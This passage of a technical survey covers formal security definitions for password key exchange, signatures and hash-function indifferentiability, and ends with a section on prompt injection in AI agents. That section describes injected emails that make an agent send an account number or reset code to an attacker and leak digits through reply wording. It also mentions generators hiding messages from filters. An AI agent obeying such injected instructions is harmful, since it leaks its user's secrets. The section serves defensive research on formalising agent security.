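2. The attacker may make one guess at Alice's password and one at Bob's. A correct guess makes that person's session *compromised*, and a wrong guess makes it *interrupted*. The trusted party tells the attacker whether the guess was correct.
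3. The attacker decides when Alice receives her key. If her session is compromised, the attacker also chooses the key. If her session is fresh, Bob entered the same password and he received a key while his session was fresh, she gets the same key as Bob. In every other case she gets a new random key. The same rules apply to Bob.

An attacker who controls Alice or Bob also chooses the key. After a wrong guess, step 3 gives people random keys rather than an error message because many protocols behave this way. In EKE2, for example, neither side can tell from the two messages that something went wrong.

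Canetti and colleagues considered two simpler designs. One would keep the trusted party for ordinary key exchange and let the environment tell the real system from the ideal one with probability 1/N. But the composition theorem requires the two systems to be indistinguishable, and a single N does not suit users whose passwords come from different distributions. The other would have the trusted party choose the passwords. Nobody else would then know anything about them, so the definition could not describe a password that had partly leaked or resembled another.

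When the environment chooses the passwords, a secure protocol has to withstand every efficient way of choosing them. The environment may give Alice identical or similar passwords for two servers and tell the attacker one of them. It may use her password in another, insecure program, or give her a misspelt password and Bob the correct one. The server that corrects typing errors fails in the last case, because the simulator would have to produce a message containing the correct password, which it doesn't know.

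In all these cases, the attacker's chance of breaking a session is at most negligibly higher than its chance of guessing the password outright, given everything it has learned elsewhere. If a leak has narrowed Alice's password down to 20 equally likely candidates, an attacker who tests one of them on her session succeeds with probability 1/20. The protocol's designer doesn't have to predict or quantify the leak.

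It is hard to see how a game could do the same. Its winning condition would have to specify how much of the attacker's success is due to lucky guessing, which depends on everything the attacker knows. In the ideal system, the attacker must submit its guess to the trusted party, which checks it against the actual password. This is the best argument for using simulation for passwords, and it holds even if no one wants to replace the protocol with a trusted party in a larger proof.

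Requiring explicit guesses also makes protocols more complicated. In an earlier protocol by Katz, Ostrovsky and Yung, Alice sends an encryption of her password under a public key from a common reference string, and Bob replies with an encryption of his. The simulator generates the string, so it can decrypt the attacker's message and submit the password inside as a guess. But if the attacker plays Bob, the simulator has to send Alice's ciphertext first, with an arbitrary value in place of the password. If the attacker's guess then turns out to be correct, Alice's ciphertext contains the wrong password, and the simulator can't work out which key the attacker will compute. A game-based proof can stop at this point because the attacker has won, but a simulator has to continue.

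Canetti and colleagues solved the problem by having Bob send an additional encryption of his password at the start and later prove in zero knowledge that both of his ciphertexts contain the same password. If the attacker plays Bob, the simulator now reads the guess before it has to send anything. If the attacker plays Alice, the simulator encrypts nonsense at the start, reads the guess from her message, encrypts the correct password if the guess was right, and fakes the proof. The resulting protocol has six rounds. It needs setup, as UC commitments do, and a similar argument shows that no protocol can meet the definition without setup.

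The stricter definition may also require stronger assumptions. *On the UC-(In)Security of PAKE Protocols Without the Random Oracle Model* (Kumar and Xu, 2025) analyzes Katz, Ostrovsky and Yung's protocol under a stronger assumption than its game-based proof needs.

As late as 2018, Skrobot and Lancrenon wrote in *On Composability of Game-Based Password Authenticated Key Exchange* that most password protocols of practical interest had been studied in game-based models. But in the Internet Research Task Force's 2019–2020 competition to select password protocols, every second-round candidate had a UC analysis.

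### A protocol that sends no messages

*A Universally Composable PAKE with Zero Communication Cost* (Roy and Xu, 2023) presents TrivialPAKE, a protocol in which Alice and Bob each pick a random key and output it without sending any messages. Their keys are extremely unlikely to match, but the protocol still meets the UC definition.

The simulator only has to make the trusted party give Alice and Bob unrelated keys. As soon as Alice starts, the simulator submits an impossible guess at her password, such as a symbol that no password contains. This interrupts her session, so when the simulator asks the trusted party to deliver her key, she receives a random one. The simulator does the same for Bob. The environment receives two independent random keys in both systems, so the simulation is perfect.

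Forbidding impossible guesses does not help, because the simulator can submit any word from the dictionary instead. If the word is wrong, the trusted party gives Alice a random key. If it is right, the simulator may set her key, and it picks a random one.

The flaw is in step 2 of the trusted party's rules. A guess in that step is meant to represent a real attacker replacing a message with one of its own, but the rules let the ideal attacker guess at any time, even when the real attacker only relays messages. The simulator can therefore attribute every mismatch between the keys to interference, including mismatches that the protocol itself causes.

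TrivialPAKE doesn't endanger anyone, since nobody else learns either key. It also satisfies the game of 2000, but game-based definitions usually state correctness as a separate requirement. In UC definitions, correctness often follows from the rules of the trusted party. For example, the trusted party for commitments always gives Bob the bit that Alice committed to.

Canetti and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. They required protocols to be "non-trivial", meaning that two honest parties with the same password agree on a key if the attacker only relays their messages. They wanted to exclude an "empty" protocol in which nobody outputs anything, which a simulator can imitate by never requesting a key. An empty protocol can realize any two-party functionality this way. Requiring an output rules out empty protocols but not TrivialPAKE, which does produce outputs. Roy and Xu list four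 later papers on UC password protocols that do not check correctness. Two of them build on key exchange functionalities with the same flaw, because the ideal attacker can use an "interfere" command to give a party a random key.

### Nine proposed repairs

The simplest of Roy and Xu's nine repairs is to require correctness separately. The other eight restrict the simulator. A simulator is *reasonable* if it delivers keys and, except with negligible probability, makes no guess in a session where the attacker only relays messages. A stricter version also forbids guesses before the attacker has changed its first message. One can replace "except with negligible probability" with "never", and one can ask for a single simulator of this kind or require every successful simulator to be like this. The combinations compare as follows:

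| Restriction on guesses | Some successful simulator obeys it | Every successful simulator obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never if the attacker only relays | Equivalent to correctness | Equivalent to correctness |
| Almost never before the first change | Equivalent to correctness | Equivalent to correctness |
| Never if the attacker only relays | Equivalent to correctness | Unachievable |
| Never before the first change | Equivalent to correctness | Unachievable |

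For protocols that already meet the UC definition, having a reasonable simulator is "equivalent to correctness". If a reasonable simulator exists, both sessions stay fresh when the attacker only relays messages, so the trusted party gives Alice and Bob the same key. The environment can't distinguish the two systems, so the real protocol must also give them the same key. In the other direction, a simulator for a correct protocol can't make unnecessary guesses. It isn't given the password, and a wrong guess would produce different keys where the real protocol produces equal ones. It also can't safely guess early, because the attacker may never change a message.

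The two unachievable repairs fail for a technical reason. Anyone can modify a successful simulator to submit a pointless guess once in 2¹²⁸ runs. The modified simulator still succeeds, but it is no longer true that it "never" guesses.

Requiring correctness separately is easy to understand, but it applies only to the real protocol, so the composition theorem does not carry it over to larger protocols. Designers who use the protocol inside a larger one have to prove correctness again for the larger one. Restrictions on the simulator often compose more easily, but they change the definition of UC security.

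It would be neater to change the trusted party's rules. Roy and Xu prove that this can't work. Suppose that some trusted party F were realised by exactly the password protocols that are both secure and correct:

1. A version of Bellovin and Merritt's protocol is secure and correct, so it realises F with some simulator S.
2. If an attacker replaces every message with a meaningless symbol, Alice and Bob output independent random keys. S must be able to make F produce this result.
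3. A simulator for TrivialPAKE can run S, feed it meaningless symbols as if an attacker had sent them, and pass its commands on to F.
4. F then gives Alice and Bob independent random keys, exactly as TrivialPAKE does. TrivialPAKE therefore realises F, although it is not correct.

The messages are not part of the ideal system, so the trusted party cannot distinguish an attack from a useless protocol. Any command that lets the simulator reproduce the effect of real interference also lets it produce that effect when there was no interference.

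The solution is to add a third party, the *router*, so that the trusted party can detect interference. Alice and Bob can communicate only through the router, over tamper-proof channels. An honest router forwards every message unchanged, so an attacker must corrupt the router to change a message. The trusted party knows who is corrupt, so it can accept guesses only from a corrupt router or a corrupt partner. If everyone is honest, TrivialPAKE has no simulator, because nobody may interrupt a session. Roy and Xu proved that, for protocols that always output a key when everyone is honest, the new definition is equivalent to the old one plus correctness. To rule out the empty protocol as well, the trusted party has to deliver the keys on its own initiative, which requires guaranteed message delivery and careful rules about the order of events.

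### Signature functionalities

A trusted party for signatures has to connect an abstract guarantee with actual strings, since other protocols send signatures and store them. Simplified, it might work like this:

1. When the signer asks for a signature on a message m, the attacker supplies a string σ to serve as the signature, and the trusted party records m and σ.
2. Anyone may ask whether σ is a valid signature on m. If the pair is on record, the answer is yes. If an honest signer has never asked to sign m, the answer is no. If m is on record with a different signature, the attacker decides.

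The specification lets the attacker write the signatures because it doesn't restrict what they look like. The protection against forgery is in step 2.

These rules correspond closely to the forgery game. The simulator generates a key pair and runs the real signing and checking algorithms. The two systems then differ only if the checking algorithm accepts a signature on a message that an honest signer never signed, which is a win in the game. Conversely, if some attacker can win the game, the environment can run that attacker and submit its forgery for checking, which the real system accepts and the ideal one rejects.

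Small changes to the rules can change which schemes meet the specification. If step 2 also rejected every new signature on an already signed message, a scheme that lets anyone turn one valid signature into another for the same message would fail, although it can pass the usual forgery game.

Canetti and Rabin proposed a signature functionality and claimed that every scheme that passes the forgery game realises it. Backes and Hofheinz (2003), in *How to Break and Repair a Universally Composable Signature Functionality*, proved that no signature scheme realises it. They then gave an improved functionality that a scheme realises if and only if it passes the forgery game. Canetti (2003), in *Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication*, also corrected flaws in an earlier definition and remarked that finding a sound one is "not a trivial task".

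With the repaired functionality, any signature scheme that satisfies the game-based definition also satisfies the simulation-based one. The simulation-based definition helps people who design larger protocols, because they can analyse a protocol with the trusted party and then use any scheme that satisfies the game-based definition.

### Whether tests would have caught the errors

The password functionality was too lenient and the signature functionality too strict, but both sets of rules looked plausible to experts. Readers tend to imagine an attacker who uses each power the rules grant for its intended purpose. The definition depends on what *any* simulator can do with those powers, which becomes clear only in a proof.

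A related problem arose when cryptographers defined password protocols in which the server stores only a hash of the password. An attacker who steals the hash can search the dictionary by hashing one word after another, so the ideal attacker is also allowed to test words. But the trusted party's rules let the simulator test the whole dictionary before the real attacker had computed a single hash. Two papers proposed letting the simulator test a word only after the real attacker had hashed it. This rule was too strict, because the environment can find the password by computing hashes itself, and the simulator still can't test any words if the attacker hasn't hashed any.

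One possible safeguard is to publish every ideal functionality with a list of properties it provably implies. Canetti and colleagues did something like this in 2005 when they showed that their definition implies security in the 2000 game, security against an eavesdropper who knows the password, and the ability to build a secure channel. TrivialPAKE passes all three tests. It passes even the last one because the trusted party for the channel also lets the ideal attacker interrupt sessions, so a channel that never delivers a message is acceptable. A list of security properties would therefore not have exposed the flaw. Roy and Xu recommend that designers also try to prove or disprove that a UC definition implies correctness.

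Canetti and Rabin had applied the right test to their signature functionality by comparing it with the forgery game, but their result was wrong. The comparison still helped, because it gave Backes and Hofheinz a precise claim to refute. It seems sensible to check, at a minimum, that protocols everyone considers good realise a functionality and that useless or insecure ones do not. The signature functionality failed the first check and the password functionality failed the second.

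Whether a UC definition implies a game-based one can also depend on the version of the game. Xu (2025), in *Does the UC-Security Notion for PAKE Imply Game-Based Security?*, found a counterexample showing that the standard UC definition does not imply security in Katz, Ostrovsky and Yung's variant of the 2000 game. A stricter UC definition, in which the trusted party no longer tells the attacker whether a guess was correct, does imply it.

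## Hash functions, where the composition theorem stops applying

The security proofs for EKE2 and many other practical schemes treat the hash function as a random oracle. Real hash functions process a message block by block, and attackers can exploit this structure. Cryptographers therefore use a simulation-based condition, *indifferentiability*, to decide whether a hash function can safely replace a random oracle. Its composition theorem seemed to cover every scheme until 2011, when three cryptographers described a simple protocol for checking stored files that is secure with a random oracle but useless with most hash functions that satisfy the condition.

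### From a random oracle to a hash function

A random oracle is the imaginary public function from the encryption proofs, and the only way to learn anything about its output on x is to query x. Zhandry (2021) writes in *Redeeming Reset Indifferentiability and Applications to Post-Quantum Security* that proofs using a random oracle are the only known evidence of security for many of the most efficient schemes.

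No real function can securely replace a random oracle in every scheme. In *The random oracle methodology, revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real function replaces it. A more modest aim is to idealise only a small component of the hash function and prove that building the full function from it adds no weakness.

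The component is usually a *compression function* f, which turns two strings of, say, 256 bits into one. The hash function divides the message into blocks m₁, …, m_b, starts from a fixed string V₀, and computes

Vᵢ = f(Vᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

for each block in turn. The simplest design outputs the last state, V_b. Leaving padding aside, anyone who has the hash of a message M can then compute the hash of M followed by another block m, as f(H(M), m), without knowing M. This is a *length-extension attack*. If a program authenticates messages by hashing a secret key followed by the message, an attacker can extend a message and compute the correct tag for it. A random oracle would not allow this, so the design is flawed even if f is perfect.

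One repair is to apply another function, g, to the last state and output g(V_b). The attacker no longer sees the state, so they cannot continue from it.

### A simulator for the compression function

Checking only whether a design's outputs look like a random oracle's would miss the flaw, because the flawed design's outputs do look random to someone who cannot compute f. Real attackers can compute f, and they need to do so to carry out length extension.

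Maurer, Renner and Holenstein (2003), in *Indifferentiability, Impossibility Results on Reductions, and Applications to the Random Oracle Methodology*, defined a test that gives the distinguisher access to the components too. In the real system, it can query the hash function H and the ideal components f and g. In the ideal system, it can query a random oracle R, and a simulator S, which may also query R, answers in place of f and g. The hash function is indifferentiable from a random oracle if some efficient simulator makes

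|Pr[D outputs 1, given H, f and g] − Pr[D outputs 1, given R and S]|

negligible for every efficient distinguisher D.

For the repaired design, the simulator can work like this:

1. For a new query f(V, m), it returns a random string and records the query and answer.
2. For a new query g(V), it searches its record for a chain of f-queries that leads from V₀ to V. If it finds one, with blocks m₁, …, m_b, it asks R for the hash of this message and returns the answer. Otherwise it returns a random string.
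3. It repeats its earlier answer to any repeated query.

A distinguisher that computes a hash from f and g therefore gets the same result as it would from querying R. The simulation fails only if two chains reach the same state, or if the distinguisher guesses a state before f has produced it.

The original design has no such simulator. The distinguisher can query R on m₁ to get its hash z, and then query the simulator for f(z, m₂). The answer should be the hash of the combined message m₁ ‖ m₂, but the simulator is not given m₁ and cannot recover it from z.

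Maurer, Renner and Holenstein had used indifferentiability mainly to explain why hash functions cannot replace random oracles. As Maurer and Renner (2016) recount in *From Indifferentiability to Constructive Cryptography (and Back)*, Jean-Sébastien Coron and colleagues argued in 2005 that indifferentiability could also justify constructing a hash function from a compression function. Cryptographers later proved that many candidates for the SHA-3 standard were indifferentiable from a random oracle.

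### The composition theorem

Suppose that an attacker A plays a security game against a scheme that uses the hash function. By the theorem, there are an attacker B and a distinguisher D, about as efficient as A, the game and the simulator together, such that

Pr[A wins with the hash function] ≤ Pr[B wins with a random oracle] + D's advantage.

If the scheme is secure with a random oracle and the hash function is indifferentiable from one, both terms on the right are small. The proof takes three steps:

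1. B runs A and uses the simulator to answer A's queries to f and g.
2. D runs the whole game, including A, and outputs 1 if A wins. In the real system, D is running A's game with the hash function. In the ideal system, it is running B's game with the random oracle.
3. The probabilities that A and B win therefore differ by at most D's advantage.

The simulator above queries R at most once for each answer, so B makes no more queries than A. Maurer, Renner and Holenstein described indifferentiability as necessary and sufficient for safe replacement in "any cryptosystem". On this reading, a designer could prove a scheme secure with a random oracle and then choose any hash function that met the condition.

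### A file that the server has deleted

*Careful with Composition* (Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, 2011) gives a counterexample. A client stores a file M on a server and periodically checks that the server still has it. For each check, the client sends a fresh random challenge C, and the server must answer with H(M ‖ C), the hash of the file followed by the challenge. The client computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.

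The security game has two stages:

1. The first attacker receives a random p-bit file M and outputs a state of at most n bits.
2. The second attacker receives the state and a random s-bit challenge C, but not M. It wins if it outputs H(M ‖ C).

With a random oracle that returns r-bit strings, attackers who make q queries in total win with probability at most

q/2ᵖ⁻ⁿ + 1/2ʳ + q/2ˢ.

The first term bounds the chance that the second attacker reconstructs the file from the state, the second term bounds the chance of guessing the answer, and the third term bounds the chance that the first attacker queried the right challenge in advance. For a one-gigabyte file, a state, challenge and output of 256 bits each, and 2⁶⁰ queries, the bound is about 2⁻¹⁹⁶, so a server has to keep essentially the whole file to pass.

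If the repaired hash function replaces the oracle, the server no longer needs to store the file. A gigabyte contains about 31 million blocks of 256 bits. The server processes them all, keeps only the last state Y, which takes up 32 bytes, and deletes the file. When a challenge C arrives, it computes g(f(Y, C)), which equals H(M ‖ C), so it always passes the check.

The attack works even if f and g have no weaknesses, because one can process the file before learning the challenge and then continue from a short state. Ristenpart and colleagues call this property *online computability*, and every indifferentiable hash function suggested for practical use had it. It is desirable because it lets a computer hash a long file without holding all of it in memory.

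The protocol is modified from one in the storage system SafeStore, which hashes the challenge before the file. That order is secure because the server cannot start hashing until the challenge arrives, and then it needs the whole file. Ristenpart and colleagues did not expect that anyone had deployed the insecure order, but the usual reading of the composition theorem implied that both orders were equally safe.

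### Two simulators without a shared memory

The proofs that the hash function is indifferentiable and that the composition theorem holds are both correct. The error is in applying the theorem to a game with two attackers. *Salvaging Indifferentiability in a Multi-stage Setting* (Mittelbach, 2014) explains the problem by following the simulator through both stages.

Step 1 of the proof requires giving each attacker its own copy of the simulator. The first attacker queries its copy for 31 million values of f, and the copy records the chain from V₀ to Y. The second attacker receives Y and C, and queries a new copy for f(Y, C) and then for g of the result. This copy has no record of how Y arose, so it finds no chain from V₀ and returns a random string instead of the correct answer, R(M ‖ C). The real f is a fixed function, so it needs no memory to be consistent between the stages.

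The simulator could answer correctly if it kept its record from the first stage to the second. But the record contains the file, and the game allows only 32 bytes to pass between the stages. An attacker B built from such a simulator would break this rule, so we could conclude nothing from its success about the game with a random oracle. The distinguisher in step 2 has no such limit because it runs everything with a single simulator. B's game and the ideal system are therefore no longer the same, and the proof cannot connect them.

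Ristenpart and colleagues believed that nobody had noticed this restriction before, because earlier work left it implicit in its descriptions of attackers. They restated the simulation-based theorem using games written as program text, which made it easier to check because a reader can see how many attackers there are and what each receives.

### Games inside and outside the theorem

The theorem covers *single-stage* games, in which one attacker keeps all its memory throughout. These include the usual games for encryption and signature forgery. Some definitions divide the attacker into two programs, one that chooses the messages and another that guesses which one the challenger encrypted. The theorem still applies if the first can pass everything it knows to the second, since a single attacker could then play both parts. It would also apply if the first could pass only a limited amount, as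 long as there was room to include the simulator's record.

*Multi-stage* games restrict what the attackers can tell each other, often to exclude a trivial win. In *deterministic* public-key encryption, for example, the same message always gives the same ciphertext under a given key, which makes encrypted data easier to search. Anyone who can guess the message can check the guess by encrypting it. In the game, therefore, a first attacker chooses unpredictable messages without seeing the public key. A second attacker then receives the key and a ciphertext and guesses which message it contains. If the first could tell the second what it had chosen, they would always win.

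Password protocols raise a similar difficulty. In the game of Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway, a password generator works separately from the attacker. If the generator may use the hash function when choosing passwords, it is an additional stage. The game for *non-malleability* of hash functions also has multiple stages, and it was the only formal definition Ristenpart and colleagues knew of that covers length extension. The theorem therefore does not prove that indifferentiable hash functions resist length extension in this sense, although such resistance was a main motive for designing them.

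The problem extends beyond the stored-file game to deterministic encryption, even though online computability doesn't obviously help an attacker there. Ristenpart and colleagues showed that indifferentiability alone cannot imply security in these games. Their counterexample adds a storage service to the ideal component, where attackers can leave data and collect it later. The hash function never uses the service, and it remains indifferentiable because a distinguisher already has its own memory. But the first attacker against deterministic encryption can now use the service to pass the messages to the second. No designer would use such a component, so the counterexample is not an attack on real hash functions.

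### Resetting the simulator

An obvious remedy is to require a simulator that works without shared memory. *Reset indifferentiability* does this by letting the distinguisher return the simulator to its initial state at any time. Ristenpart and colleagues proved a composition theorem for this condition that also covers multi-stage games, because each attacker can have a fresh copy of the simulator.

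However, no hash function that an attacker can compute online satisfies the condition. If one did, the theorem would make the stored-file protocol secure, which it is not. Ristenpart and colleagues extended this result to a broad class of hash functions that read the message once. In *Impossibility Results for Indifferentiability with Resets*, Luykx, Andreeva and colleagues (2012) proved that no construction that extends an ideal function to longer inputs can meet the condition, however many times it reads the message. The stored-file attack shows the difficulty, because a simulator without memory would have to find the hash of a gigabyte of data from a 32-byte state.

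Allowing only one reset does not help, since Baecher, Brzuska and Mittelbach (2013) showed in *Reset Indifferentiability and its Consequences* that this apparently weaker condition is equivalent to the full one. Naito, Yoneyama and Ohta (2012), in *Reset Indifferentiability from Weakened Random Oracle Salvages One-pass Hash Functions*, instead compared the hash function with a weaker ideal oracle. A designer then has to prove that the scheme is secure with that oracle. Another proposal, resource-restricted indifferentiability, explicitly limits the simulator's memory, but Mittelbach reports that its inventors gave no hash function that satisfies it.

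Zhandry later found that reset indifferentiability is achievable for inputs of a fixed size, if the simulator may depend on the distinguisher. Suppose P is an ideal permutation of 512-bit strings that anyone can compute in both directions. To hash a 200-bit string x, one pads it with zeros, applies P and keeps the first 256 bits. A distinguisher can apply P to the padded x and then reverse P on the result, which should give the padded x back. The simulator has no memory in which to keep x, so it hides an encoding of x in the 256 bits that the hash function discards. This requires x to fit there, and Zhandry proved that the construction fails the condition if input and output together are longer than 512 bits. The result is useful for schemes with short messages, but hashing long files remains impossible under this definition.

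### Proofs for particular games

The remaining option is to prove security in the game directly. Ristenpart and colleagues did this for several deterministic and related encryption schemes, with hash functions built like the repaired one above. In these schemes, the sender hashes the public key along with the message. The first attacker does not know the key, so it is unlikely to make any of the queries needed to encrypt the messages it chose.

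Mittelbach turned this idea into a general condition. A game is *unsplittable* for a given hash function if attackers gain almost nothing by starting a hash computation in one stage and finishing it in another. The ordinary composition theorem then holds, since no copy of the simulator needs another's record. The condition applies, for example, if every hash computation begins with a key that only the last attacker receives and the earlier ones cannot guess. Mittelbach used it to extend the result for deterministic encryption to more hash functions than the direct proof covered, including the widely used HMAC. It also covers *message-locked encryption*, which lets a storage provider recognise identical encrypted files and keep only one copy.

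Even the stored-file game is unsplittable for a hash function that processes its input twice, such as Zipper Hash. The server must reread the file after the challenge arrives, so a short state from the first pass is not enough. Security here depends on the game and the hash function together, so a condition on the hash function alone could not determine it. Zhandry observes that reset indifferentiability is exactly what composition in all multi-stage games requires, so any weaker general condition must fail to cover some of these games.

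### What "any context" can mean

A composition theorem guarantees a component's security only in contexts that its model can describe. Here the model had one attacker with unrestricted memory, and "any cryptosystem" meant any system whose security could be expressed in terms of such an attacker. More recent work makes the restriction explicit. For example, *Translating Between the Common Haar Random State Model and the Unitary Model* (2025) limits its general composition theorem to single-stage games.

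In the full version of their paper, Ristenpart and colleagues discuss similar limitations of universal composability. The UC theorem lets a protocol run alongside arbitrary others, but the environment and the attacker can exchange messages throughout. The theorem therefore may not preserve a property that depends on keeping attackers apart.

Before relying on either theorem, a designer has to write down the security goal of the larger system and check whether a single attacker could carry out every hostile role. Some goals fit neither single-stage nor multi-stage games. For example, an attacker may spend years analysing a hash function and store a short summary for use in later attacks. *(Quantum) Indifferentiability and Pre-Computation* (2024) points out that single-stage games don't cover this attack because the summary is limited in size, and multi-stage games don't cover it because they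 require efficient attackers and the preparation here is unlimited.

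## Prompt injection in AI agents, defined both ways

In the cases so far, the designers know exactly what the honest parties' programs do. An AI agent also relies on a language model, whose behavior nobody can specify that precisely. An attacker can exploit this with *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent is only supposed to read. In 2026, researchers proposed a game-based definition of security against such attacks and another that resembles a simulation-based one. The game covers almost any attack on an AI system, but no program can decide who has won it. The other definition comes with machine-checked proofs, but it covers only leaks, and only agents that plan their actions before they read anything untrusted.

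### From benchmarks to definitions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks using a language model and *tools*, such as one for sending email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number in the page's address. If the model follows the instruction, fetching the page sends the number to the attacker. This can happen because the model receives Alice's request and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

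Developers usually test defences with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of attacks, and report how many succeed. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. But an attacker needs only one success. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack that works with probability p takes about 1/p attempts on average. At a success rate of two in 1,296, an attacker who sends one email per attempt would need about 650 emails on average.

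A bigger problem is that attackers can invent attacks that are not in the benchmark. Dongol cites a study in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve defences and got past all of them, although the reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero. A game-based definition covers every efficient attacker with the stated powers, so a benchmark can show that a system fails the definition but cannot show that the system meets it.

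### A game for any AI system

Villa and colleagues' game applies to any AI system, from an image classifier to an agent. They divide the system's work into two phases. In the *learning* phase, the developer trains a model on selected data, in one or more rounds. In the *inference* phase, the system produces a result from the model, a prompt (the user's request) and a context (such as the developer's instructions or the text of an email). An agent's result may be a program that calls tools.

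A result satisfies the predicate φ if it is correct, useful and harmless given the prompt and context. A system is *p-complete* if, for every efficient way of choosing the prompt and context without access to the model, its result satisfies φ with probability at least p. Its ordinary error rate is then at most 1 − p.

The definition lists four powers that an attacker may have: seeing the model, replacing training data, querying the trained model, and supplying the context. For a given selection of these powers, the game runs as follows:

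1. The challenger carries out the learning rounds. In each round, an attacker with the relevant powers may see the current model and replace the training data.
2. The attacker, possibly after querying the trained model, chooses a prompt and a context. If it lacks the power to supply a context, the challenger leaves the context empty.
3. The challenger runs the system and obtains a result.
4. The attacker wins if φ rejects the result and the win is not trivial.

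An attacker could win trivially by training the model to claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. A second predicate, applied to the record of the whole game, has to exclude such wins.

The attacker's advantage is

Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If a system normally fails 4% of the time and an attacker can make it fail 10% of the time, the attacker's advantage is six percentage points. To carry out a prompt injection, the attacker must be able to supply the context. The game also lets the attacker write the prompt, although in the email example Alice writes it.

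Subtracting the error rate can make a vulnerable system look fairly secure, because the definition of completeness covers every efficient choice of prompt and context, including hostile ones. Suppose a well-known injected sentence makes a system fail nine times out of ten. A program that chooses contexts for the completeness test can use that sentence too, so p is at most 10% and the ordinary error rate is at least 90%. No attacker can then have an advantage of more than ten points. The advantage therefore means little unless p is close to 1, and in that case completeness already rules out reliable injections that an attacker could find without access to the model.

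### A judge that nobody can program

Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", because correctness and usefulness have no algorithmic definition. In one of their examples, a user asks when the next meeting is, and the system gives the correct but useless reply that it follows the current one.

In the forgery game, anyone with the public key can check whether an attacker has won. With prompt injection, a critic who presents an attack must also persuade people that the result is bad. This is easy if the agent has sent Alice's account number to a stranger, but a developer can dispute less obvious cases. Villa and colleagues accept that φ depends on who sets the system's objectives. If a developer wants the system to tell users that elephants can fly, that answer satisfies φ.

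The predicate also checks only one run at a time. Villa and colleagues argue that all confidentiality problems reduce to ensuring that results satisfy φ. But suppose an injection makes Alice's agent end its reply with "Best wishes" if the last digit of her account number is even, and "Kind regards" if it is odd. Both endings are acceptable in an honest reply, so φ should accept both. One can detect the leak only by comparing runs with different account numbers. Encryption games include such a comparison, because the attacker has to tell two messages apart, but this game does not.

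### Combining a generator and a checker

Since φ can combine several requirements, Villa and colleagues propose dividing the work between two systems. A generator produces a result that should meet one requirement, such as being helpful. A checker then decides whether the result meets another, such as being harmless. The user receives the result if the checker accepts it, and an empty answer otherwise.

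Their theorem states that the combination is complete and secure if both parts are. The proof turns an attacker on the combination into one attacker on the generator and another on the checker, and adds their failure rates. If no attacker can make the generator fail more than 3% of the time or the checker more than 2%, the combination fails at most 5% of the time. The proof never evaluates φ, so it holds even though φ is not implementable.

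However, the argument has a gap. If the generator proposes only answers that are helpful but harmful, and the checker correctly rejects them all, both parts meet their requirements but the user gets an empty answer. The theorem holds only if φ accepts the empty answer in these cases. Since φ does not depend on the rejected proposal, it must accept an empty answer to any request for which this could happen, including requests that have a good answer. A system that refused all such requests would then also pass.

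The theorem also assumes that the checker resists attack, but the checker reads the same untrusted context as the generator, so an injection can target both. Villa and colleagues raise a similar objection to Conseca, a system in which one language model writes a security policy for another. They also discuss a 2025 theorem by Ball and colleagues, which shows that a malicious generator can hide a harmful message in its answer so that no efficient filter detects it. Villa and colleagues reply that such a generator would not meet their definition of completeness, but they accept that a checker may have to be about as complex as the generator.

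### Private training data and useful models

Villa and colleagues also claim that the usual approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness. In the game they examine, the attacker supplies all but one of the n training records, along with two candidates for the last. It then sees the trained model and guesses which candidate the challenger used.

They consider a classifier that learns from labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Their proof swaps the labels in the training data one at a time until they are all reversed, much like the chain of 41 scenarios for witness indistinguishability. If no attacker can detect a single swap with an advantage above ε, the classifier's answers can change only a little along the chain, although a useful classifier would have to reverse them. Its accuracy is therefore at most

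½ + nε,

assuming that the learning method treats the two labels alike.

With 10,000 pictures and ε equal to one in a million, the limit is 51%, hardly better than tossing a coin. But with ε equal to one in 10,000, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no useful limit. The conflict is therefore with the negligible advantage cryptographers usually require. A weaker privacy guarantee could still allow a useful model. Villa and colleagues recommend removing confidential records before training, or having φ reject results that reveal them.

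### Relative security

Dongol's definition compares an agent with a version of itself that ignores injections, so it doesn't need a universal judge. It applies to *plan-then-execute* agents, in which a trusted planner turns Alice's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The language model helps carry out the steps, and a program called a *monitor* allows or denies each tool call.

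The *reference agent* has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. A *leak* consists of two runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees different things. An agent is *relatively secure* if it meets this condition:

If two runs of the agent leak a difference between secrets s₁ and s₂, then some two runs of the reference agent also leak a difference between them.

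The attacker must send the same content in both reference runs, but this content may differ from what it sent the real agent.

In two of Dongol's examples, Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. In the second example, the agent also has access to a password-reset code, which it needs for another task.

| | Meeting Reply | Reset Code |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the two runs | Free on Tuesday, or free on Thursday | Code 4711 or code 9023, with the same calendar |
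| Injected instruction | "Send your calendar" | "Also include the reset code" |
| What the attacker receives | A different calendar in each run | A different code in each run |
| What would make the reference agent leak the same difference | A genuine meeting request | Nothing |
| Verdict | Relatively secure | Not relatively secure |

The model obeys the injection in both cases. In Meeting Reply, the attacker gains nothing from this, because a polite request for a meeting would have produced the same calendar. No email can make the reference agent send the reset code, so that leak comes from the injection alone.

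The verdict on Meeting Reply applies only to the injection in the table. It also doesn't mean the agent did what Alice wanted, since she had authorised it to answer meeting requests and the attacker's email was not one.

### How close this is to simulation

Relative security resembles a simulation-based definition in two ways. The reference agent serves as an ideal system, so whatever it discloses is acceptable, and for everything that happens in the real system, something must exist in the ideal one. But relative security requires only a pair of reference runs, not a simulator that reproduces what the attacker sees, and one may choose the attacker's input to those runs with full knowledge of the secrets.

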